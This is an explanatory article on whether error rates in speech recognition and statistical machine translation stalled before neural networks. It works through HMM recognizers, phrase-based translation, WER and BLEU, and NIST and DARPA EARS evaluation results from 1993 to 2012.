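# Stalled error rates in speech recognition and machine translation before deep learning

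## How did speech recognizers and translation systems work in the 2000s?

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Through the 2000s, both fields used statistical models fitted to large collections of examples, and progress in both seemed to slow. Error rates on conversational English, especially on a collection of telephone calls named Switchboard, nearly stopped falling. Translation scores rose slowly as laboratories added data and money. Then, between about 2010 and 2017, neural networks (models built from many simple numerical units whose connection strengths adjust during training) cut errors sharply in both fields. The episode is a useful case for studying how a plateau in AI ends, but judging it requires some knowledge of how the older systems processed sentences and how researchers measured performance.

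### From sound to words

The typical speech recognizer of the 2000s used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each producing short frames of sound. Gales and Young (2008) describe the full system in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, and one of their examples, the utterance "Stop that", can illustrate every part of it.

The recognizer first cuts the recording into overlapping windows of around 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them, and compresses the measurements into a short list of numbers. It then adds how fast each number is changing and how fast that rate is itself changing. This produces a list (a vector) of about 40 numbers for each window. If "Stop that" lasts 0.7 seconds, the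 recognizer produces 70 vectors, and the later steps use only these vectors.

English has about 40 basic sounds, or phones. A pronunciation dictionary lists "stop" as *s t oh p* and "that" as *th ae t*. Each phone has its own small HMM, usually with three states, so the seven phones of "Stop that" make a chain of 21 states (ignoring the silence at either end). At every frame, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with a fixed probability for each, so the same chain can match both slow and fast speech. With 70 frames and 21 states, each state covers a little over three frames on average.

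Each state also needs a rule for how likely it is to produce a given vector. A single bell curve is too simple, because speakers of different sexes and accents pronounce the same phone differently and the data has several humps. Recognizers therefore used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves. For state *j* and sound vector *x*:

$$b_j(x) = \sum_{m} c_{jm}\, N(x;\ \mu_{jm}, \Sigma_{jm})$$

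Here $N$ is a bell curve in about 40 dimensions with centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$, and the weights $c$ add up to one. Nobody has to label the frames by hand. Training starts from a crude model, estimates the probability that each frame belongs to each state, recomputes the centres, spreads and transition probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

A phone's sound also depends on its neighbours. The "oo" in "mood" differs from the "oo" in "cool", and the *p* in "stop that" loses its burst of air because a consonant follows. So builders gave each phone a separate model for every possible pair of neighbours. With 40 phones, that makes 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 models. Most of these had little or no training data, so builders merged similar states across the models until between 1,000 and 10,000 states remained.

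All of this made up the acoustic model, which scored how well the sound fit a proposed string of words. The model assumed that, once the state was known, each frame was independent of the frames around it, which is plainly false for speech. The rate-of-change figures in each vector were a workaround for this.

The language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, regardless of the audio. Recognizers used n-gram models, which predict each word from the one, two or three words before it. In the simplest version, the probability of "that" after "stop" is the number of times "stop that" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "stop" occurs. Many valid word sequences never appear in the text, so developers moved a little probability from the sequences that did appear to those that did not.

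The recognizer wants the words *W* that are most probable given the sound *X*. By Bayes' rule that probability equals $p(X|W)\,p(W)$ divided by $p(X)$, and since $p(X)$ is the same for every candidate, it drops out:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W\ p(X|W)\,p(W)$$

The first factor comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. Acoustic scores are not properly normalized, so in practice engineers multiplied the logarithm of the language-model score by a constant, typically between 8 and 20, and added a penalty for each word. They found both values by experiment.

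There are too many possible sentences to try them all. Instead, the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best-scoring path into each state at each frame, because a worse path into the same state can never end with a higher score. After the last frame, the program traces the best path back to recover the words. With a large vocabulary, even this is too slow unless the program also discards unpromising paths early, which risks losing the right one.

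Competitive systems added many components to this basic design. *The SRI March 2000 Hub-5 Conversational Speech Transcription System* (Stolcke, Bratt and colleagues, 2000) describes a recognizer that processed each conversation in four passes. The first used a two-word language model. The second produced a lattice, a compact graph of the likelier sentences. The third searched that lattice with a three-word language model and finer acoustic models, and the last re-ranked a list of the best candidates. Other standard additions were speaker adaptation (adjusting the models to the speaker's voice), system combination (merging the outputs of several recognizers) and discriminative training, which raises the score of the right transcript relative to wrong ones. Gales and Young put the typical gain from discriminative training at around 10% fewer errors, and describe building a good recognizer as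 having become "a challenging system integration problem". A few groups had tried neural networks in place of the Gaussian mixtures, but the mixtures remained the norm.

### From German to English

Translation systems used the same equation with different variables. Given a foreign sentence *f*, they chose the English sentence *e* that maximizes $p(f|e)\,p(e)$. The second factor is again an n-gram language model, which favors output that reads like English. The first is a translation model. Phrase-based models, which translate short runs of words as units, became the dominant kind. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) compared several ways of building them in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*. Haddow and Koehn (2011), in *Phrase-based models*, still taught the approach as the "standard model", used by Google Translate among others.

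Training starts from parallel text, documents that exist in both languages. Researchers often used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which had over 20 million words in each of eleven languages. A program first works out which words correspond in each sentence pair. Haddow and Koehn give the example of "michael geht davon aus, dass er im haus bleibt" and "michael assumes that he will stay in the house". "Assumes" corresponds to three German words, "geht davon aus", and "bleibt", the last word in the German sentence, corresponds to "will stay" in the middle of the English one.

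The program uses this alignment to collect every pair of phrases in which the words in each phrase link only to words in the other. Some pairs are short, such as "im" / "in the", and others are longer, such as "er im haus bleibt" / "he will stay in the house". The phrases need not be grammatical units. For example, German "es gibt" literally means "it gives" but normally translates as "there is", and neither phrase is a grammatical unit. When Koehn and colleagues allowed only grammatical phrases, the restriction eliminated over 80% of the pairs and made the translations worse.

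The result is a phrase table, in which each pair of phrases has a probability based on how often the two occurred together as a pair. In Haddow and Koehn's table, the translations of "den Vorschlag" include "the proposal" at 0.62, "'s proposal" at 0.11, "a proposal" at 0.03, and many less likely translations, including the incorrect "it" at 0.007. Koehn and colleagues collected 3.15 million distinct phrase pairs of up to four words from 320,000 sentence pairs.

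The tutorial for Moses, an open-source toolkit for building such systems, shows a toy model translating the German sentence "das ist ein kleines haus". For "das" alone, the best entry in the phrase table is "the", with probability 0.4, against 0.1 for "this". For the pair "das ist", the table gives "this is" 0.8 and "it is" 0.2, so translating the two words together avoids the mistake of starting with "the". The program builds the English from left to right, one phrase at a time. It keeps many partial translations and drops those that score too low after it adds an estimate for the words not yet translated. For these five words, it generated 453 partial translations and discarded 272 of them early.

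The highest-scoring translation is "this is a small house". Scores are sums of logarithms, so they are negative, and those closer to zero are better. This sentence gets −1.833 from the phrase table, −27.091 from the language model and nothing for reordering, for a total of −28.923 after rounding. Another candidate, "it is a small house", gets −30.327. Nearly all of the 1.40 gap comes from the phrase table, since the logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, and the language model scores the two sentences as about equally good English.

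The basic translation model handled word order crudely. It penalizes each jump by the distance between the end of one German phrase and the start of the next one translated. The Moses manual gives the example "ein haus ist das", which should be translated as "this is a house". To produce that, the program must translate the fourth German word first, then the third, then the first and second, making jumps of 3, 2, 3 and 0 for a total penalty of 8. At the default settings, this penalty is high enough that Moses outputs "a house is the" instead. Moses produces the right sentence when the weight of the reordering penalty is set to zero, but that setting lets it reorder other sentences too freely. Since no single setting suits every sentence, the manual recommends tuning the weights for each language pair on a set of sentences held back from training.

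Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, gave these weights a proper footing. Multiplying a translation model by a language model is the best possible rule only if both models are true, they point out, and both are poor approximations. They proposed to score each candidate with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, h_m(e, f)$$

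In this log-linear model, each $h_m$ is one piece of evidence, such as the logarithm of the language-model probability, and each $\lambda_m$ is a weight learned from data. The old rule is the special case with two pieces of evidence and both weights equal to one.

Och and Ney tested learned weights on German–English conversations about appointments and travel, with 58,073 training sentences and 251 test sentences. Learning the weights for the same four components raised BLEU, a translation score with a maximum of 100, from 43.9 to 49.7. Adding a word-count term, a second language model and a conventional dictionary raised it to 55.2. The task was narrow and the test small, so those gains may not carry over to news text. The scheme also made it easy to add components, because each could be one more $h$ with its own weight. By 2011, Haddow and Koehn's list of components included translation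 probabilities in both directions, word-by-word checks on rare phrases, and a reordering model that learned separate patterns for each phrase pair.

### Word error rate and BLEU

For speech, the score is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recognizer's output with a human transcript and counts the words substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), then divides by the number of words *N* in the human transcript:

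$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*Babel*, Harper's briefing for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, works through a famous example. The speaker said "it is hard to recognize speech", and the recognizer wrote "it 's hard to wreck a nice beach". The contraction counts as correct. "Wreck" and "beach" are substitutions for "recognize" and "speech", and "a" and "nice" are insertions. Four errors over the six words spoken give an error rate of 66.67%. Because insertions count, the rate can go above 100%.

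Translation has no single right answer to line up against. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it computes a precision, $p_1$ to $p_4$: the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. The counts are clipped, so a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score a perfect 7/7 on single words against a reference about a cat on a mat; with clipping it gets 2/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

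$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty is 1 if the output's length *c* is greater than the reference length *r*, and $e^{\,1 - r/c}$ otherwise. It therefore lowers the score only when the output is shorter than the reference, and lowers it more the shorter the output is.

Take "this is a small house" as the only reference. "It is a small house" matches four of its five single words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word runs. Those fractions multiply to exactly 1/5, and the fourth root of 1/5 is 0.669. Two other outputs show how the parts of the formula behave:

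| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is a small house | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.669 |
| this is a little house | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 1 | 0 |
| is a small house | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

The second is a good translation but scores zero, because it shares no four-word run with the reference. The third isn't a sentence, yet it scores highest. However, Papineni and colleagues meant the score for whole test sets, not single sentences. It pools the counts over all the sentences in the set, where such errors should largely cancel out.

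A BLEU score depends on the number of reference translations. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" reports that one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, on the same text. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same test with the same references.

### The test sets and the government evaluations

Switchboard is the most important test in the speech half of this history. Texas Instruments recorded it in 1990–91 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes it, *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (1993) contains about 260 hours of speech from about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers from across the United States. An automated operator connected callers who did not know each other and gave them a topic. According to LDC's manual, the calls average six minutes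 and total about three million words.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular evaluations in which laboratories transcribed the same unseen calls. Later papers most often cite Hub5'00, the evaluation from 2000. Its test set has about 11 hours of speech from 20 unreleased Switchboard calls and 20 calls from CallHome, a separate collection of unscripted telephone conversations between native speakers (LDC, *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech*, 2002).

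CallHome is much harder than Switchboard. In the autumn 1997 evaluation, a system from the contractor BBN got 35.5% of words wrong on a later Switchboard collection and 53.7% on CallHome, according to figures published by ISIP, a speech group at Mississippi State University. An error rate for "Hub5'00" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers both halves or, as in many later papers, only the Switchboard half.

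NIST (2000) reported results for both halves together. The best single system, from Cambridge University, replaced 15.2% of the 42,993 reference words with wrong ones, omitted 7.7%, and inserted extra words equal to 2.5% of the reference total, for a WER of 25.4%. It made at least one mistake in about 65% of the utterances. The weakest entry had a WER of 49.1%. NIST also merged the sites' outputs by a kind of vote, which gave a WER of 25.1%. The scoring was fairly forgiving, because a list of rules treated variant spellings of words like "uh-huh" as equal, and laboratories that found bugs could send in corrected runs afterwards.

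A new series of evaluations followed in 2002. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists English telephone speech among the tasks for 2002, 2003 and 2004. From 2005 until the last listed round, in 2009, the recordings were of meetings. So there was no new official test of English telephone speech in the second half of the decade, and anyone tracing progress over those years has to rely on the results laboratories reported on older test sets.

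NIST tested translation systems in a similar way. In the 2005 round, participants ran their own systems on 100 Arabic news articles, 100 Chinese ones, or both, and submitted only the output (NIST, 2005). The articles dated from December 2004 and January 2005, and training data had to predate December 2004, so no system could have seen them. NIST computed BLEU scores using independent human translations from four agencies as references. Google came first in both languages, with 0.5131 for Arabic and 0.3531 for Chinese. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute came second, with 0.4657 and 0.3073. NIST cautioned that the tests were meant to support research and did not show how well a system would perform in actual use.

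Absolute and relative improvements are often confused in both fields. In the 2000 speech test, SRI's system had a WER of 30.2% and Cambridge's had 25.4%, an absolute difference of 4.8 percentage points. Cambridge therefore made about 16% fewer errors (4.8/30.2), which is the relative difference. NIST's vote lowered the rate from 25.4% to 25.1%, a gain of 0.3 points, or about 1% relative. Speech researchers mostly quote relative reductions, because removing a fifth of the errors is a comparable achievement whether the rate falls from 50% to 40% or from 10% to 8%. On an ordinary graph, the second drop looks five times smaller, so a field that removed a fifth of its errors every year would still seem to be levelling off. NIST's own history chart, which Harper reproduces, avoids this by using a logarithmic axis, on which equal relative reductions look the same size. BLEU rises as translations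 improve, and papers usually multiply it by 100 and report gains in points, so a two-point gain in translation can't be compared directly with a 20% relative reduction in speech errors.

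## Did speech recognition error rates stop falling?

Error rates on conversational English kept falling until the end of 2004. The official tests then moved on to other kinds of speech, and the next large documented gains on Switchboard came from neural networks in 2011. Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) spread a different account, arguing that accuracy had "flat-lined" in 2001 and that almost nobody had noticed. Fortner got the date wrong, and probably the cause, but he was right that reported progress on this task had slowed.

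### The record from 1993 to 2011

The earliest figure for Switchboard is a WER of about 78% from 1993, cited in *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003), which describes Cambridge University's 2002 recognizer. It is a poor baseline because the researchers who produced it mainly wanted to identify topics and speakers, and they trained on only a small part of the collection. In the first full evaluation, in April 1995, the best system had a WER of 43% with speaker adaptation and 50% without, according to ISIP.

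Three IBM papers help fill in the record for later years. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes the recognizer that won the 2004 evaluation. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) review earlier results before reporting their own neural ones.

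| Date | Test | Best WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Switchboard, early experiment | about 78% | Hain and colleagues |
| April 1995 | Switchboard | 43% | ISIP |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II | 35.1% (weakest site 42.5%) | ISIP |
| March 2000 | Hub5'00, both halves | 25.4% | NIST |
| March 2000 | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 19.3% | Saon and colleagues, 2015 |
| April 2002 | RT-02: Switchboard, Switchboard-II and mobile calls | 23.9% | Hain and colleagues |
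| Spring 2003 | RT-03: Switchboard and Fisher calls | 20.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| Autumn 2004 | RT-04 | 15.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Undated, before 2015 | Switchboard, apparently Hub5'00 | 14% | Saon and colleagues, 2017 |

RT-02, RT-03 and RT-04 are NIST's Rich Transcription evaluations from 2002, 2003 and 2004. Fisher is a collection of about 2,000 hours of telephone calls from 2003, in which paid participants talked to strangers about a set topic.

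The test calls change from row to row, so the WER column can't be read as a single curve. Switchboard-II was much harder than the original Switchboard. Cambridge's 2002 system, run on older test calls from both, had a WER of 29.2% on Switchboard-II and 16.4% on the original. A good part of the drop from 35.1% in 1997 to 19.3% in 2000 therefore comes from the change of test. Fisher calls were also easier than the Switchboard calls that NIST used alongside them. On RT-03, one BBN recognizer had a WER of 28.6% on the Switchboard calls and 20.3% on the Fisher calls (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005, *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*).

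### Fortner's essay and the NIST chart

Fortner's evidence came from NIST's history chart, which plots error rates on a logarithmic axis. The May 2009 version, in Harper's briefing, starts in 1988 and covers error rates from 1% to 100%. Each series of tests has its own line, including those for people reading aloud with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words, spoken air-travel enquiries, broadcast news and conversation. Conversational English has several lines (Switchboard, Switchboard II, Switchboard Cellular and Fisher) because NIST kept changing the calls it used. Some labels give the computing time allowed, such as "10X" for ten hours of processing per hour of sound, and a band near the bottom marks the range of human transcription error.

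According to Fortner, accuracy reached 80% in 2001 and stayed there, while people managed up to 98%. Extra data and faster computers no longer helped. He added that a group at Carnegie Mellon had checked for improvement in 2006 and found none, though he gave no figure. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, NIST had stopped testing conversational speech, and no project in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition.

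Fortner attributed the stall to the way recognizers work. A recognizer picks the likeliest words, but no collection of text can cover more than a sliver of what people might say. One estimate he cited put the number of possible sentences at $10^{570}$, compared with the trillion words of text that Google had published in 2006. The meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unusual words, which a system that favors common words tends to get wrong. Attempts to supply grammar and meaning had also disappointed. Programs that parse sentences were right about 80% of the time on unrestricted text, and in 2005 Microsoft shelved MindNet, a project that tried to work out word meanings from dictionary definitions. People had once expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but Fortner concluded that computers would need something like intelligence before they could transcribe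 a conversation.

Fortner's 80% is about right for the year 2000, when the best system had a word error rate of 19.3% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. But Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on the economics blog EconLog (2010), looked up the NIST chart and found that Fortner had reproduced only the Switchboard line, which ends in 2002. The conversational line that Fortner left out continues to 2004 and keeps falling.

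### The same calls in different years

Even on Switchboard, recognition improved between 2000 and 2002, although the reported error rates barely changed. Cambridge had the best overall result in both years, with a WER on calls from the original Switchboard collection of 19.3% in 2000 and 19.8% in 2002. The 2002 test used new calls, but Hain and colleagues also ran the 2002 system on the calls from 2000. Its WER on those was 16.4%, a relative reduction of 15% in two years on the same recordings.

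That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the Cambridge team could tune the system on the 2000 calls during development. Their paper also reports results for the 2002 recognizer's first pass, which came from Cambridge's 1998 system and so predates the 2000 test. Its WER was 31.7% on the 2000 calls and 35.6% on the 2002 calls, so the new calls were about 12% harder. Scaling the 19.8% down to adjust for this gives roughly 17.6%, or 9% fewer errors than in 2000. Errors probably fell by 9% to 15% over those two years, so the error rate was still falling, but slowly.

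Other pairs of results on a fixed test point the same way:

| Test | Earlier system | Later system | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, both halves | 30.0% (Dragon, 1998) | 25.4% (Cambridge, 2000) | 15% |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 19.3% (Cambridge, 2000) | 16.4% (Cambridge, 2002) | 15% |
| RT-03 | 20.4% (best entry, 2003) | 16.1% (IBM, 2004) | 21% |
| EARS progress test | 17.5% (BBN/LIMSI, 2003) | 13.5% (BBN/LIMSI, 2004) | 23% |

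The Dragon row is the weakest, because NIST included the company's 1998 system for comparison and it may not have been the best that year. Still, progress if anything sped up after the date when Fortner said it stopped. The reductions up to 2002 took about two years each, while those after 2003 were larger and took about eighteen months.

### EARS

The faster progress coincided with DARPA's EARS program, short for Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text. *What's New in Government-Sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology, reports that DARPA launched the program in 2002, when error rates on telephone conversations were still around 25–30%. The agency wanted transcripts good enough for people to read instead of listening to the recording, according to a copy of its program description kept by the digital-rights group EFF.

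Phil Woodland of Cambridge set out the targets in slides for a program meeting, Woodland (2004), in *EARS STT Overview*. Errors on English telephone speech were to fall fivefold in five years, and errors on English broadcasts threefold in three and a half. Both goals work out at about 27% fewer errors every year. The systems also had to become much faster, ending at one hour of processing per hour of speech. DARPA would decide whether to continue on the basis of these targets. (The program covered Arabic and Mandarin as well.)

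The program measured progress with a fixed "progress test" of Fisher calls and of broadcasts from February 2001. Participants ran their systems on it each year but never received the correct transcripts or detailed results, so they could not tune them to the test. Its results are therefore the cleanest evidence on error rates in this period.

| Year | Telephone target | Telephone result | Broadcast target | Broadcast result |
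|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (baseline) | | 27.8% | | 18.0% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 13.5% | 9.6% | about 9.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | no result | 6.0% | no result |
| 2007 | 5.6% | no result | | |

The 2004 telephone figure of 13.5% is from the joint system of BBN and LIMSI, a French laboratory. *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, by Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues, reports that IBM had the best telephone results that year on both the new test and the progress test, so the field's lowest error rate may have been slightly below 13.5%. The 2004 broadcast figure is inferred from *Advances in Transcription of Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues, which reports that the BBN/LIMSI system cut errors on the progress tests by 51% for telephone speech and 47% for broadcasts. A 47%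 cut from the broadcast baseline of 18.0% leaves about 9.5%.

The program met its targets in both years. The first year's drop, from 27.8% to 17.4%, overstates the progress. The baseline came from BBN's 2002 systems, and Cambridge had beaten every other entrant in the 2002 evaluation by a statistically significant margin, so part of the drop came from catching up with the best existing work. The second year's drop doesn't have this problem, and the system also became much faster. The 2003 BBN/LIMSI system needed 480 hours to process one hour of speech, and its successor needed about 18.

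All this was done with hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures. IBM's most valuable new technique applied discriminative training to the sound vectors as well as to the models that scored them, which lowered the WER on RT-03 from 20.6% to 19.2%. In a separate comparison, letting each phone's model depend on three neighbors on either side instead of two lowered WER by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues judged that the extra training data, mostly Fisher calls, contributed about as much as the new algorithms. That is hard to reconcile with Fortner's statement that more data had stopped helping.

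EARS ended after the 2004 evaluation, before its two hardest telephone targets came due. Reaching a 10.0% error rate in 2005 would have required cutting errors by another quarter in a year, with half the processing time. In slides, Woodland had already described the targets after 2004 as "extremely challenging", and DARPA may have expected EARS to miss them.

The two public explanations from 2010 for DARPA's change in funding differ, and neither cites a statement from the agency. Fortner wrote that DARPA shifted its money after accuracy levelled off. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the voice-systems company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had changed the funders' priorities. DARPA turned to GALE, a program begun in 2005 to interpret large volumes of foreign speech and text, mostly for security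 purposes. September 11 can't be the whole reason, since EARS began the year after the attacks. But Olive (2006), in slides presenting GALE for DARPA, listed the advances made under EARS among the things that made GALE possible. That fits a change of priorities better than a decision to abandon failing research. Fortner's claim that accuracy levelled off before the money moved doesn't fit the error rates.

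### Dictation and broadcast news

Most of the replies to Fortner came from people who worked on, or used, other kinds of speech recognition. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the Dragon dictation software, objected that a single accuracy figure means nothing unless the task is defined. He wrote that dictation went well beyond 80% accuracy. His comment survives in *Rest in Peas*, a post by kmaclean (2010) on a speech-software forum. Pieraccini made the same point about telephone menus, where engineers could tune a recognizer to accuracy in the high 90s on a narrow task. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* objected that Fortner had overlooked voice search and dictation on mobile phones.

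These are reasonable defenses of speech recognition as a product, but they don't refute the narrower claim about conversation. Foley partly conceded that claim, describing conversational speech as a different task that other technologies were "still tackling". Pieraccini's reply has held up best. He wrote that if the field kept teaching and supporting the subject, "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe".

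Speech recognizers had long done worse on casual speech than on careful speech. *Learning string edit distance*, a paper on modelling pronunciation, reports that in the summer of 1996 the same technology got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard but fewer than 5% wrong when people read aloud. Dictation is closer to reading aloud, because one person speaks into a nearby microphone, knowing that a machine will transcribe the words. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether dictation software kept improving through the decade. Bahner quoted an article in which Nuance claimed that version 9 of its NaturallySpeaking program was 99% accurate straight after installation, a 20% improvement over version 8 from 2004. But version 8 could also reach 99% once the user had read a prepared script aloud, so some of the progress was in removing that step. These figures are also the vendor's own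 and don't come from a public test.

Broadcast news has a better record, and through 2004 it followed the same course as telephone speech. Besides the progress-test results, *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports about 22% fewer errors than BBN's system of the year before, across all its development tests. Thousands of hours of additional broadcast audio contributed most to the improvement. The record then ends here too, because the later rounds that NIST lists used only meetings.

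### What happened between 2004 and 2011

The evidence is thin for the years in which a plateau is most plausible. It includes Fortner's remark about Carnegie Mellon in 2006. In addition, IBM's own researchers in 2015 placed the "height of technological development" for Gaussian systems in 2004, with the 15.2% result. They did not mention any later Gaussian system that improved on it.

The third is the 14% figure. In 2017 Saon and colleagues wrote that error rates on Switchboard had been 14% "just a few years ago", before neural networks brought them down to 8.0% and then lower. Taken at face value and dated to 2011, that would mean a fall from 15.2% to 14% in about seven years, or roughly 1% fewer errors a year. Under EARS, the field had been removing about 20% of errors every eighteen months, so progress would have almost stopped.

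However, both figures in that comparison are questionable. IBM's researchers gave no date or system for the 14%, and it may not be a Gaussian result. Two years earlier, Saon and colleagues had written that many groups could "easily reach" 12–14% with neural networks and much simpler systems. The 15.2% comes from RT-04, a harder test than the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, which is the source of the later figures. The 2015 paper lists the 15.2% with the 43% of 1995 and the 19.3% of 2000 as though all three were scores on one task.

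The 2017 paper gives some idea of how much this matters, because it also reports results for its new recognizers on the old official tests. One network with a WER of 7.2% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 had 10.1% on RT-04. Hub5'00 may be easier partly because 36 of its 40 Switchboard speakers also appear in the training data. If the ratio between the two error rates had been the same for IBM's 2004 system, its 15.2% on RT-04 would correspond to about 11% on Hub5'00, which is better than the 14% from years later. This conversion is crude, since a Gaussian system and a neural network may do badly on different calls. Even so, it suggests that the best system of 2004 was still hard to beat when neural networks arrived.

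The plateau in conversational English therefore lasted at most about seven years, from late 2004 to 2011, not the decade that Fortner's date implies. How fast errors fell during that period is uncertain. IBM's unadjusted figures imply about 1% fewer errors a year, but they show no visible improvement after a rough allowance for the easier test. The end of official testing and the end of DARPA's push on English telephone speech are much better documented than the stall itself. In 2007, a laboratory that had beaten IBM's result would have had no current official test on which to show it.

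## Did machine translation stop improving?

Machine translation had no such gap in testing. NIST (2002) set up evaluations of Arabic–English and Chinese–English translation that ran into the next decade, and from 2006 the annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) held shared tasks for European languages. Researchers still spoke of a plateau. Sennrich (2016), in the talk *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau*, credited neural networks with ending one.

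A plateau could mean that scores stood still, that they rose by less each year, or that they rose only because training data grew. For most of the language pairs that researchers tracked, scores did not stand still. Yearly gains shrank for Chinese–English and probably for English–German, but not for Arabic–English. Published scores can't show whether the gains came only from more training data, though better methods clearly contributed.

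### Arabic and Chinese in the NIST tests

The table lists the best BLEU scores, multiplied by 100, in the track that limited teams' training data. The scores come from NIST for 2005 and from its later releases, NIST (2006), NIST (2008) and NIST (2009).

| Year | Arabic, whole test | Arabic, newswire only | Chinese, whole test | Chinese, newswire only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
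| 2006 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| 2008 | 45.6 | 51.6 | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| 2009 | 47.7 | 56.3 | – | – |

(Teams in the GALE program had already had access to the 2009 Arabic test, so that row gives the best result from outside GALE. The best GALE team scored less than a point higher.)

Arabic and Chinese translation did not decline as their test scores suggest. Arabic scores got much worse in 2006 and had not recovered by 2009, and Chinese scores fell throughout, but the test material changed over the same period. The 2005 test contained only news articles. NIST added newsgroup posts and broadcast transcripts in 2006, and web text in 2008. The sources had also changed between 2004 and 2005. LDC's *NIST 2004 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation* lists five sources for the Chinese documents, including the Hong Kong government, while the 2005 test used two news agencies.

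The newswire columns are a better guide, but the articles still changed from year to year. Google had the best Arabic newswire score in 2005, 2006 and 2008, with 51.3, 48.1 and 51.6. It's unlikely that Google's system got three points worse in a year, so the 2006 articles were probably harder.

The number of reference translations matters even more. In 2006, part of the test had four references and part had only one. Google's Arabic newswire score was 48.1 on the part with four references and 26.5 on the part with one.

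NIST also changed the scoring program in 2009. When there are several reference translations, the program uses the length of one of them to calculate the brevity penalty. It had used the shortest, and now used the one closest in length to the machine translation. NIST had published scores under both rules in 2008. The new rule lowered Google's Arabic score by 0.3 points and IBM's by 2.3, at a time when a good team gained about two points a year.

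### The same documents in 2008, 2009 and 2012

NIST had a remedy for all this. In 2008 it gave participants a second set of documents, the progress test, on the condition that they translate it, send in the output and delete every copy. Teams that came back in later years translated it again. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) puts the three rounds side by side, all scored with the same program. These are the sites that took part in all three:

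| Site | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic: BBN | 41.9 | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Arabic: University of Southern California | 40.3 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| Chinese: BBN | 30.6 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Chinese: University of Southern California | 29.9 | 32.3 | 31.9 |
| Chinese: National Research Council Canada | 24.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 |

The best Arabic score in this group rose by 1.9 points in the first year and by 5.7 over the next three, which is again 1.9 a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown in Arabic. The best Chinese score rose by 1.7 points in the first year but by only 1.5 over the next three.

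Some of BBN's Arabic gain was catching up, because Google, which isn't in the comparison, beat it by 2.2 points on the main 2008 test. The best Arabic system in the field may therefore have gained five or six points in four years, rather than BBN's 7.7. However, BBN's 2008 entry merged the outputs of several systems and its 2012 entry was a single system, so the comparison understates its gain. For Chinese, BBN was already level with the leaders in 2008, so its total gain of about three points is a fair estimate for the field. The Canadian team gained nearly nine points, but it began almost six points behind BBN and finished less than one ahead.

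### Asking people

BLEU measures translation quality indirectly, and its scores can be misleading when comparing different kinds of systems. WMT also collected human judgments every year, but from 2007 its judges ranked five translations of each sentence. These rankings showed which system was best that year, but not whether it was better than the best system from five years earlier.

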